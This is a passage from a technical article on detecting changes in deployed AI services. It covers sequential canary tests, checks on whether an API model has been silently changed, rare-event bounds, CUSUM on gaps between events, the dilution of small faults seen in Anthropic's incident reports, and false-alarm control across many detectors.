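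Their nonparametric test draws a confidence band around the whole distribution of delays for each version. The bands narrow as data arrive and stay valid however often the operator checks them. The test raises an alarm once there is any point at which the two bands don't overlap. In one canary, the alarm took about 65 seconds at a 1% false alarm limit. The estimated increase in median delay was between 11 and 255 milliseconds, so the developers knew that the release was slower long before they knew by how much. An operator of an AI service could apply the same test to response times or to scores from a model judge.

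For events, the test compares the times between successive events on each version. It detected a drop in successful video starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's previous tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. They were designed to be run only once, but developers had been repeating them to get answers sooner. In simulations of identical versions by Lindon and colleagues, constantly repeating either of two standard tests gave false alarms in more than half of the runs, while the sequential test gave none.

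The gap test assumes that the gaps on each version are independent and that their distribution stays fixed, though it doesn't assume a Poisson process. A daily cycle changes that distribution. Lindon and colleagues consider a fixed distribution a reasonable assumption for frequent events, because the test is over quickly, and suggest the multinomial test for less frequent ones.

For refusals on the invented service, the multinomial test is clearly better. With an even split and rates of 1.0% and 1.3%, it would take about six hours to detect the difference, while the gap test's confidence bands would take roughly two days to separate. The bands take longer because they allow for any difference in the shape of the distribution, when the operator only needs to know whether refusals have become more frequent. Two days also include two full daily cycles, which violate the gap test's assumption.

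### Sending the same prompts again

Only someone who controls the release can run a canary. Many operators access their model through an API, and the provider may change the model, its numerical precision or the servers without telling them. These operators can check for such changes by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a two-sample test. The test sends the same prompts, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article to continue, to a reference copy of a model and to a provider's API, then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If answers agree more within a source than between sources, the models probably differ. The test can estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce by shuffling the answers between the two sources many times.

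They first tried the method on models they had altered by adding a watermark or storing the weights at lower precision. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected the typical alteration about three times in four. They then tested 31 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. A difference does not always mean lower quality. On coding problems, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps.

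*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of the text instead, such as its tone and the variety of its words. It tests each feature separately, using a stricter significance level to allow for the number of tests. The operator can learn something about how the writing changed from these tests, but the study used thousands of generated texts per model.

### Tracking log probabilities

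Comparing long answers every hour gets expensive. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These carry far more information than the chosen token alone, because a small change to the model usually shifts all of them slightly.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a single letter, "x", and requests one token of output. The log probabilities vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, because the server processes requests in batches and requests in the same batch can affect each other's results. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests before a possible change and several after it, then calculates the average absolute difference between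 the two sets of averages.

They monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers hourly over more than four months, though they observed the average endpoint for only about 83 days. Each hour they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of these changes involved models with public weights.

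The limit of 12 standard deviations cannot easily be converted into a false alarm rate, because successive comparisons share almost all their data and the differences may not be normally distributed. Chauvin and colleagues had no record of real changes to check their results against, so they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer, and two others declined to share details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a specific change, and the number of changes the method missed is unknown.

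The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

### Prompts where two answers tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes B3IT, a method that needs only the model's answers. It runs the model at temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most probable token. For most prompts, a small change to the model doesn't change which token is most probable, so the answer stays the same. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, the model gives sometimes one and sometimes the other, because of rounding and variation between servers. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and then one of the two answers stops appearing.

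The method has three steps:

1. Send many short random prompts three times each, and keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Sample each of these prompts 50 times to record how often each answer occurs.
3. At every later check, send five of the prompts three times each and compare the answers with the record.

One prompt would not be enough. When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt, three samples all match a quarter of the time by chance, so an alarm triggered whenever one answer was missing would be false in a quarter of checks. Averaging over five prompts greatly reduces this problem.

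To compare costs, Chauvin and colleagues altered nine open models by known amounts and calculated what hourly checks would cost at GPT-4.1 prices. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a changed model above an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing, same budget | 0.61 | about $2.20 |
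| Model equality testing, larger budget | 0.88 | $67 |

B3IT therefore costs about a thirtieth as much for a similar score. Log-probability tracking is even cheaper where it is available, at $0.14 a year in its own evaluation. But these scores don't give a false alarm rate. An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so even a threshold with a 1% chance of a false alarm per check would produce about 88 false alarms a year.

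In the field test, B3IT monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. To count as a change, the difference had to stay below a limit for at least four days and then above it for at least four. This rule reduces false alarms, but it also means that confirmation takes four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one. Two more may be related to another notice, and the remaining five have no outside confirmation. In a separate survey, tied prompts could be found for 78% of 131 endpoints.

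An operator monitoring refusals can apply the idea by choosing prompts that the model refuses about half the time. Suppose a change multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.3 on every prompt. A prompt with a 50% refusal rate then gives about 21 times as much evidence as one with a 1% rate, so 350 test requests give as much evidence as 7,400 ordinary ones. However, borderline prompts exaggerate the change. Their refusal rate would rise from 50% to 56.5%, and the operator would still need live traffic to find out how many users noticed.

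### Changes that each design misses

A canary comparison cancels out anything that affects both versions, including faults. If a tool vendor's outage triples errors on both the old version and the canary, the canary's share of errors stays the same. The same applies if a provider changes a model that both versions call, or if the operator changes the labeller for both. A canary can also harm the old version, for example if its additional tool calls use up a shared rate limit. Once the release is complete, the comparison is no longer possible unless the operator keeps some traffic on the old version.

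Fixed prompts cannot detect changes in what users ask. Such changes probably caused the threefold rise in refusals in Kireyev's data. Short test prompts also leave out tools and long conversations, and a few requests an hour can miss a fault that affects only some servers, as in Anthropic's 2025 incidents.

The table shows how an ordinary count on live traffic and the two designs would respond to different causes.

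| What changed | Refusals or errors on live traffic | Canary against old version | Fixed prompts to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new version refuses more | Rise | Differ | Usually react |
| The provider changes a model both versions use | May rise | No difference if both respond alike | Usually react |
| A tool has an outage | Rise | No difference | React only if they use the tool |
| Users ask for different things | May rise | No difference if both respond alike | No reaction |

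If refusals rise on live traffic while the canary comparison and the fixed-prompt results do not change, the operator should check whether the users or the labeller have changed before investigating the model.

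## Rare events, small affected groups and many alarms

A detector with an accurate baseline can still be of little use if the event almost never happens, if a fault affects only a few users, or if hundreds of other detectors are raising false alarms at the same time.

### When no events have occurred

Suppose the operator of the invented service worries about an output so harmful that even one per million requests matters. The service handles 240,000 requests a day, and the first day passes without such an output. What can the operator conclude about the rate?

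If each request independently has a probability p of producing the event, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−np) when p is small. It falls to 5% when np is 3.0, so 3/n is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, provided n is above 30. After one day without an event on the invented service, the limit is 1 in 80,000. Lowering it to 1 in a million takes 3 million requests without an event, or 12.5 days.

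The rule assumes that the labeller catches every real event. If it catches only 60% of them, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n. As before, false positives cause more trouble. A filter that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs would produce 24 false flags a day, while a real event occurs about once every four days, so people have to check each flag before counting it as an event.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, the rule also applies to subgroups. A customer who sends 1% of the traffic makes 2,400 requests a day, so a day with no events shows only that this customer's event rate is probably below 1 in 800.

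Limits for separate groups should not be averaged to get a limit for the whole. If 50 tools each complete 1,000 calls without a failure, the limit for each tool is 0.3%, but the limit for all 50,000 calls together is 0.006%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits gives an even more conservative limit.

### Charts of the time between events

At one event per million requests, the invented service expects 0.01 events an hour. The three-sigma limit is then 0.31, so every event raises an alarm. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019) points out that counts of very rare events are usually zero over any reasonable period, and that waiting for the period to end delays detection. The alternative is to chart the time between events. *The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines for quality improvement* include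 an example from a hospital where, each time a patient got a catheter-related bloodstream infection, staff charted the number of days since the previous one.

The simplest gap chart raises an alarm when two events come too close together. On the invented service, a limit of 69 minutes gives about one false alarm a year. This chart is poor at detecting increases, because even after a fivefold rise in the event rate the average gap is still 20 hours. Fang, Khoo and Lee (2013), in *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring*, cite comparisons in which CUSUM and smoothed averages of the gaps were faster for small and moderate changes, while adding several gaps together worked well for large ones.

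A CUSUM on gaps updates after each event:

new total = max(0, old total + k − gap).

Gaps shorter than k raise the total, and longer ones lower it. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, calculated good values of k and the alarm threshold for many cases. If the invented service needs to detect a fivefold rise, with an average of 100 normal events before a false alarm, k is about 1.8 days and the threshold 4.2 days. Four events within 30 hours or five within three days are then enough for an alarm.

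The table compares this approach with two simpler rules. The CUSUM figures are Bourke's results converted to the invented service's event rate, with a separate design for each size of rise.

| Rule | Average run length | Delay, fivefold rise | Delay, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap under 69 minutes | 365 days | 15 days | 92 days |
| Three events in one day | 520 days | 8 days | 77 days |
| CUSUM on gaps | 417 days | 4.5 days | 26 days |

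With one false alarm a year, the delay approximation used for the Poisson CUSUM would give a delay of 6 days for the fivefold rise and 64 days for the doubling. The 64-day figure is much too long because a year, with only 88 normal events, is too short a run length for the approximation to be accurate for a doubling.

When traffic varies, the operator can count the requests between events instead of the days. For a fivefold rise, k is then about 437,000 requests. Bourke shows that the same designs work for event rates up to about 0.5%. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (2008) proposes a CUSUM of this kind, updated after every trial, for rare health events such as congenital malformations. If the normal rate also varies, the operator can measure each gap by the number of events expected during it. *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* (2025)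 applies gap charts with a varying baseline to pipeline accidents.

Bursts of events cause false alarms here too. Bourke tested a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the event rate, using gaps between events that were more irregular than they would be if the events were independent. In the most irregular case, the average number of events before a false alarm fell from 100 to 20. A single user retrying the same harmful prompt could set off the alarm, so the operator should count each task only once, as before.

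A gap chart also gains a new point only when an event occurs, so it doesn't change if the filter breaks and flags nothing. A separate timer can detect this, but at this event rate it has to wait about 19 days without an event before raising an alarm to keep false alarms to one a year.

### Estimating rare failure rates before release

All these methods require waiting for the event to happen. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that instead makes the failure common, measures how often it occurs under those conditions, and estimates the real rate from that measurement. The method is for developers who have fine-tuned a model to suppress a failure and still have the version from before fine-tuning.

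Fine-tuning changes the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. ALE reverses that change and then keeps going in the same direction:

log p(α) = log p(earlier) + α × [log p(earlier) − log p(tuned)] − constant.

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the earlier one. Above 0, the suppressed failure should become more frequent. The method then has three steps:

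1. Amplify the failure by generating outputs at several values of α.
2. Locate a value at which failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a straight line. This step needs no labels, because ALE estimates the shape of the curve from how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model.
3. Estimate the failure rate at that value from about 1,000 labelled outputs, and extend the line back to the real models.

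In one example, the open model Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret codes without revealing anything through its running time. An output failed if it used an ordinary equality test, and 124 of 1,024 outputs did so at α = 4.5. To extend the line, ALE also needs its slope, which it estimates by calculating how quickly the logarithm of each failed output's probability changes with α and averaging the results over the same 124 failures.

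Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with directly measured rates as low as a few failures per 100,000 outputs, and 37 were within a factor of three. In the tests on whole functions, one estimate was five times the measured rate and another was about one-eighth of it. Measuring the rarest failures directly can take hundreds of thousands of labelled outputs.

ALE requires the full token probabilities of both versions, which operators who rent a model through an API rarely have. It also assumes that the fine-tuning changed how often the failure occurs and that the linear trend extends to the real models. Reichherzer and colleagues cross-check the result by reweighting the same failures according to how likely the real model is to write them. This check avoids the assumption of linearity, but its estimates were off by a factor of ten or more in several tests because the amplified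 model rarely wrote the failures that the real model produces.

Their evidence covers one base model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. A one-in-a-million failure is more than ten times rarer than anything they tested. An estimate within a factor of three can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it is too rough to be the baseline for an alarm that should detect a doubling of the rate. The estimate also applies only to the tested prompts, and live traffic may contain very different ones.

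### Two incidents at Anthropic

A common event can be just as hard to monitor if a fault affects few requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs on August 5, 2025. At first, it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of requests. The bug had been present for 30 days when Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4.

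Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others saw none. About 30% of users of the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could make a model drop its most probable next token. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

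Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow detection. User complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company's evaluations were noisy and did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could examine. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect the increase to that day's load balancing change.

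A similar problem occurred in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes:

- From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code used a lower default level of reasoning effort.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It should have deleted the reasoning only once.
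- From April 16 to April 20, an instruction to write less reduced coding quality.

The first two changes overlapped for almost two weeks. Each of the three affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Again, neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop.

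Neither report gives hourly event counts, so it is unclear how soon a detector would have raised an alarm. An answer that misses earlier context usually causes no refusal or tool error. But some of these faults produced events that an operator could count, such as short requests on servers meant for long ones, or Thai characters in English answers. The deletion bug also caused cache misses, where the system had to process earlier text again instead of reusing stored results. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

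### How a total dilutes a local fault

An illustration with invented rates shows how much a total can hide. Suppose 2% of requests normally end in an error, and a fault raises this to 10% for 0.8% of the traffic. The overall error rate becomes

99.2% × 2% + 0.8% × 10% = 2.06%.

At one false alarm per 720 hours, the usual approximation gives a detection delay of about 640,000 requests, or 64 hours on the invented service. A detector that monitors only the affected slice needs about 78 requests from that slice, which arrive within about 10,000 total requests, or one hour.

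The gap widens as the slice gets smaller. If the affected share halves, the change in the total also halves, and the number of requests needed to detect it roughly quadruples. A detector on the slice itself needs only twice as many total requests, because half as many of them fall in the slice.

A simple threshold is enough for a slice this small. It receives 80 requests an hour, which produce an average of 1.6 errors normally and 8 after the fault. If requests are independent, an alarm set at 7 or more errors in an hour gives a false alarm about once every 880 hours and detects the fault in 1.4 hours on average. If the fault grew to affect 16% of traffic, as in the worst hour of the 2025 incident, errors across the whole service would rise from 200 an hour to 328, which almost any detector would pick up.

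Choosing the slice is hard because the operator must do it before anyone knows about the fault. Grouping requests by customer would not have isolated the routing bug if it affected many customers, since each group would contain only a few misrouted requests. To isolate it, the log has to record which server pool handled each request. Other faults may depend on region, software version or session age, so the operator will want to chart several groupings, and the number of detectors grows quickly.

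### Hundreds of detectors

An operator who charts errors separately for each of 50 tools on each of 8 models has 400 streams. If each stream gives one false alarm per 720 hours, the operator gets about 13 false alarms a day. If one real fault also occurs each day and triggers one alarm, about 93% of alarms are false, and staff will probably soon stop looking at them.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. To get one false alarm per 720 hours across all 400 streams, each stream needs an average run length of 288,000 hours, or 33 years. The evidence required grows with the logarithm of the run length, so it rises only from 6.6 to 12.6 nats, and detection takes a little less than twice as long. With one real fault a day, about 3% of alarms would be false.

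Detection may still be too slow for streams with little traffic. A bad model update may raise errors on all 50 of that model's tools without any one tool producing enough evidence to cross the stricter threshold. Methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, can lower the threshold when several streams show evidence together. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, note that setting an average run length for each stream limits the number of false alarms but not their share of all alarms.

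Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, give a method for e-detectors. With K streams, it finds the largest number r for which at least r streams have a score of

K / (α × r)

or more, and raises an alarm on the r streams with the highest scores. With 400 streams and α = 1/720 per hour, the thresholds are:

| Streams with strong evidence | Threshold for each | Evidence needed, in nats |
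|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 12.6 |
| 8, such as one tool on every model | 36,000 | 10.5 |
| 50, such as every tool on one model | 5,760 | 8.7 |

Detecting the bad update therefore takes about 30% less evidence per stream than under the fixed threshold. The streams do not have to be independent, which matters because a single outage can affect many tools. But each e-detector must remain valid given everything known from all the streams, and repeated retries can violate this condition.

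An ordinary limit on the false discovery rate conflicts with a finite average run length. If nothing has changed, the first alarm is always false, so 100% of the alarms at that moment are false, however long the wait. Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead limit the error relative to the expected monitoring time. With α = 1/720, the average wait for a false alarm in any stream is at least 720 hours when no stream has changed. Real changes weaken this guarantee because they lower the thresholds for the other streams. With seven real changes, the guaranteed minimum falls to 90 hours.

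An operator who wants at most 10% false discoveries on average at any moment in the first 720 hours has to make α ten times smaller, which requires another 2.3 nats of evidence per stream.

In simulations with 100 streams, Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that their method identified more of the real changes, and sooner, than a CUSUM method adjusted for repeated looks. Bayesian methods did better when the changes followed the probabilities they assumed in advance. These simulation results may not carry over to tool errors. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) extends false discovery control to networks in which streams come and go, as they do when an operator adds a tool or retires a model.

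It makes sense to keep a detector on the total as well, because the fastest method can depend on how many streams change. Halme and Koivunen found this in simulations where changes affected between 1 and 100 of 100 streams. Giving the total half of the false alarm budget would double its required run length to 1,440 hours, but this would add only about ten minutes to the delay in detecting the rise from 100 to 130 refusals an hour.

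### Sharing baselines between streams

Many of the 400 streams will have little history. If a new model has called a tool 100 times without an error, its observed error rate is zero, and a detector that uses this as the baseline will assign the first error a probability of zero. Using one average rate for all models would avoid this, but error rates differ between models, so Cursor keeps a baseline for each tool and model.

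Partial pooling is a compromise that gives each stream's own data more weight as they accumulate. One version is

baseline = (errors + m × average rate) / (calls + m),

where m is the number of calls' worth of evidence that the average receives. If normal error rates across models average 2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, a beta distribution (a common choice for rates between 0 and 1) gives an m of about 540. The new model's baseline is then 10.8/640, or 1.7%. A model with 100 errors in 10,000 calls gets 1.05%, close to its own rate of 1%.

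The standard deviation has to be that of the true rates. The observed rates also vary by chance, so using their standard deviation would make m too small. The random-effects regression described earlier estimates the standard deviation of the true rates from all the streams together.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* supports using outside information in this way when no events have occurred, and argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative". Halme and Koivunen use pooling in a related way, to estimate the size of a change instead of the baseline. This reduced detection delays most when many streams changed slightly, but the tests used simulated normal data.

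Pooling can give an unusual stream the wrong baseline. If a new tool normally fails 5% of the time because users give it difficult tasks, a baseline pulled towards 2% will cause false alarms until enough data accumulate. A tool whose normal failure rate is close to zero gets a baseline that is too high, which can hide a real fault. The operator can reduce both errors by pooling only similar tools, such as all file searches or all calls to the same vendor.

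The average should come from a past period that somebody has checked, not from the current hours. Otherwise an outage that affects every tool will raise the shared average, and each stream will look normal.

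## How much history each detector needs and how they perform in tests

Most of the run lengths so far assume that the operator knows the normal refusal rate exactly. In practice, the operator has to estimate it from past hours of data, and a small error in the estimate can change the false alarm rate a lot.

### The cost of an estimated baseline

Suppose the invented service has only 24 hours of history. The average of 24 hourly Poisson counts has a standard error of about 2 refusals, so if the true average is 100, the operator will estimate 96 or less in about one case in 40. A three-sigma limit based on 96 raises an alarm at 126 refusals instead of 131, and false alarms come about every 6 days instead of every 24. With an estimate of 104, false alarms come only every 84 days, but the average delay in detecting a rise in the refusal rate to 1.3% increases from 2.1 to 2.9 hours.

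CUSUM is more sensitive to this error because it adds the error to its total every hour. The effect is largest when the CUSUM is designed to detect small changes. With a baseline of 96, a true average of 100 looks like a 4% rise. A CUSUM designed to detect a 5% rise then gives a false alarm after about 39 hours instead of 720.

The next table shows how more history helps. For each amount of history, one operator in ten will estimate a baseline so low that their average run length is at or below the figure shown. The figures are approximate and assume independent Poisson counts.

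| History | Limit on single hours | CUSUM designed for 130 | CUSUM designed for 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 330 hours | 240 hours | 76 hours |
| One week | 590 hours | 480 hours | 260 hours |
| 30 days | 790 hours | 600 hours | 430 hours |
| Exact baseline | 790 hours | 730 hours | 720 hours |

If refusals come in bursts of four, the standard error doubles, and the operator needs four times as many hours for an equally precise baseline. The operator also has to estimate the dispersion factor. With one day of data, the estimate has about a one in six chance of being 2.8 or less when the true value is 4. An estimate of 2.8 lowers the three-sigma limit from 160 to 150, so false alarms come every 109 hours instead of every 490.

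Nonparametric detectors need history too. A rank-based limit needs 719 past hours, as calculated earlier. An operator who uses an e-detector with a short history must set a higher limit for the normal rate. If that limit is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, it is 1.034% after one day of history and 1.013% after one week. The evidence for a rise to 1.3% is then 3.2 nats an hour with one day of history and 3.8 with one week, compared with 4.15 if the operator knows that the normal rate is 1%.

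### Recommended sample sizes

*Control Charts for Poisson Data* (Athanasiou, 2009) reports Testik's recommendation to estimate the mean for a Poisson CUSUM from at least 200 past observations. Testik found that with this much data, the chart performs about as well as one with a known mean. Collecting 200 hourly observations takes a little over eight days.

This sounds more reassuring than the table, where a week of history still leaves one operator in ten with a run length a third too short. The likely reason is that such sample size recommendations are based on performance averaged over all the baselines an operator might estimate. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, object to that average because an operator has only one baseline and usually keeps it for some time. Suppose two operators run the CUSUM designed for 130.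 The one with a baseline of 96 has an average run length of about 140 hours, and the one with a baseline of 104 has about 4,100 hours. The first operator gets a false alarm about every six days, even though the mean of the two run lengths is about 2,100 hours, nearly three times the target.

Gandy and Kvaløy simulated a CUSUM on normally distributed data with a target of 100 observations between false alarms. When they estimated the baseline from 50 past observations, the CUSUM met the target only about half the time, and in more than 20% of cases it averaged fewer than 50 observations between false alarms. Estimation error still had a substantial effect with 1,000 past observations.

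*CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (2016) concludes that making run lengths similar across operators would take "impractically large amounts" of past data. Wang and Xie assume in their tutorial that such data are usually abundant, which may be true of a factory, but an operator who restarted the baseline after yesterday's release has only 24 hours of data. Older data help only if the service still behaves as it did when they were collected, which Menssen and colleagues call a strong but necessary assumption for any limit based on historical data.

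### Raising the threshold to allow for a short history

Gandy and Kvaløy's solution is to raise the threshold enough that, with 90% probability, the average run length meets the target. They calculate the increase with a bootstrap:

1. Estimate the baseline from the past data, and find the threshold that would give the desired average run length if this estimate were exact.
2. Draw a new data set of the same size from the past data, with replacement, and repeat step 1 on it.
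3. Treat the original data as the truth, and find the threshold that the resampled baseline would actually need.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times, and raise the first threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the repetitions.

In their simulations, the guarantee, intended to hold 90% of the time, held about 87% of the time with 50 past observations and 90% with 500. Detection took only slightly longer. They also tried drawing new data from a fitted normal distribution instead of from the past observations. When the real data were skewed, this version failed to keep the guarantee, while resampling the past observations worked well, particularly with 500 of them. For limits on single observations, they prefer the fitted distribution, because a small sample contains little information about extreme values.

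With one week of history, the CUSUM designed for 130 needs a threshold of about 20 refusals instead of 18.5, which adds only a few minutes to the delay. The CUSUM designed for 105 needs a threshold of about 111 instead of 81, and its delay for a rise to 105 increases from 29 to about 41 hours. A short history is therefore a much bigger problem for an operator who wants to catch small changes.

A longer baseline can also improve detection. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* gives an example from a hospital emergency department with an average of 4.9 fever cases a day. With a 7-day baseline, the algorithm detected 8 additional cases on 47.2% of days. A version with a 28-day baseline detected them on 70.9% of days, but it also used rates instead of counts and a higher minimum standard deviation, so the longer baseline may account for only part of the gain.

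### Twenty-one detectors on the same outbreaks

Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 public health detectors on the same simulated weekly case counts. Each series covered 624 weeks, and the detectors had to find one outbreak in the last 49. The series came from 42 scenarios that varied in trend, seasonality, dispersion factor (1 to 5), and average weekly count (0.14 to 148). Some also contained earlier outbreaks, which could distort the baseline.

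The table shows six of the detectors. An outbreak counts as detected if at least one alarm occurs while it lasts. Outbreaks averaged about three weeks, so a detector that raised alarms at random would detect some. The last column gives an estimate of how many, assuming independent alarms at the same false alarm rate.

| Detector | Weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Expected from random alarms |
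|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial regression | 0.7% | 44.8% | 2% |
| Improved Farrington method | 1.0% | 43.3% | 3% |
| Poisson regression | 3.3% | 67.8% | 10% |
| EARS C1 (limit from the last seven counts) | 6.9% | 66.3% | 19% |
| Bayes 3 | 11.1% | 83.4% | 30% |
| CUSUM with a regression baseline | 44.2% | 84.4% | 83% |

The two regressions used the same baseline model and differed only in the assumed distribution. The negative binomial version's false alarm rate was close to the nominal 0.5%, while the Poisson version's was more than six times the nominal rate. Poisson regression also detected more outbreaks, but a lower limit would have increased the negative binomial version's detections too.

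CUSUM with a regression baseline had the highest detection rate of the 21 methods, but random alarms would have done almost as well.

This doesn't show that CUSUM is a poor method. Bédubourg and Le Strat used the software's default settings, which would give a false alarm about once in 500 weeks on stable, normally distributed data, but the simulated series were not stable. Across all methods, an upward trend multiplied the false alarm rate by 2.75, while annual seasonality or a dispersion factor of 5 raised it by less than 10%. Bédubourg and Le Strat warn that the results depend on the settings and the software version, and they conclude that no method was good enough for a large surveillance system.

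### Comparing detectors at equal false alarm rates

*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) used simulated daily counts, which are closer to an AI service's logs because they vary with the day of the week. The study simulated 16 types of series, each seven years long, and added outbreaks of four sizes that lasted about three weeks.

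RAMMIE, a regression method that English health authorities use for daily data, was the most likely to detect an outbreak and typically did so two to three days before the other methods. It gave false alarms on 4.7% of days without an outbreak, compared with 1.9% for the Farrington method and between 3.1% and 18.8% for four versions of EARS.

Noufaily and colleagues attribute much of RAMMIE's speed to its use of single days. They had adapted the Farrington method and EARS to daily data by using seven-day totals, which combine the first days of an outbreak with the normal days before it. A 24-hour total on the invented service has the same disadvantage, since 30 extra refusals an hour take about five hours to raise the total by three standard deviations. But RAMMIE also gave more than twice as many false alarms as the Farrington method, so part of its speed may come from a lower threshold.

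Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017) compared methods at the same false alarm rate in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*. They added simulated outbreaks to emergency department data from New York City and set each method to give false alarms 5% of the time. The best method, a smoothed average that follows trends and seasons, detected 19% of the outbreaks. An autoregressive model, which predicts each count from earlier ones, detected 16%, and a regression detected 15%. These detection rates differ much less than those in the table, where the false alarm rates ranged from 0.7% to 44.2%.

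### NP-FOCuS

None of those comparisons included a nonparametric scan over all possible start times. *A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional Pruning* (Romano, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2023) proposes one, NP-FOCuS, which uses the same pruning idea as Poisson-FOCuS. The operator chooses several cut-off values from past data. For each cut-off, the detector records whether each new observation is above or below it, and scans for a change in the share above. It then combines the results across cut-offs by taking their sum, which is good at detecting small shifts in the whole distribution, and their maximum, which is good at detecting a large change in one part of it.

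Romano and colleagues compared NP-FOCuS with a version that assumes normally distributed data. They set both to an average run length of 2,000 observations and tried three simulated series:

- When the mean of normal data rose by a quarter of a standard deviation, the parametric version was faster.
- When the variance fell and the mean stayed the same, the parametric version missed the change.
- When the mean rose but some observations were unusually high, the parametric version needed a higher threshold and was slower than NP-FOCuS.

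These are single examples, so they illustrate the trade-off without measuring its size. They also say nothing directly about the Poisson version.

Recording only whether a count exceeds a cut-off can lose information. For the invented service, a Poisson detector using the full count gains 4.11 nats an hour after hourly refusals rise to 130. With a cut-off of 120 the gain is about 2.5 nats, and with a cut-off of 100 it is about 0.7. An operator who trusts the Poisson model would therefore do better to use it. NP-FOCuS makes more sense for response times or scores from a model judge, where the shape of the distribution is often unknown. It still assumes independent observations with a stable distribution, so hourly counts would first need adjusting for traffic and the daily cycle.

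### How far outbreak counts resemble AI logs

Disease counts have many of the same statistical problems as AI event counts, so the ranking of methods by false alarm rate may carry over to AI monitoring to some extent, but the detection rates almost certainly will not.

One reason is the size of the changes. The outbreaks that Bédubourg and Le Strat simulated added between one and ten standard deviations of cases in total, spread over several weeks. A rise from 100 to 130 refusals an hour adds three standard deviations each hour, so after four hours the total exceeds that of their largest outbreaks. Outbreaks also grow and fade, while a fault in a software release often starts abruptly and lasts until somebody fixes it, which favours detectors that accumulate evidence.

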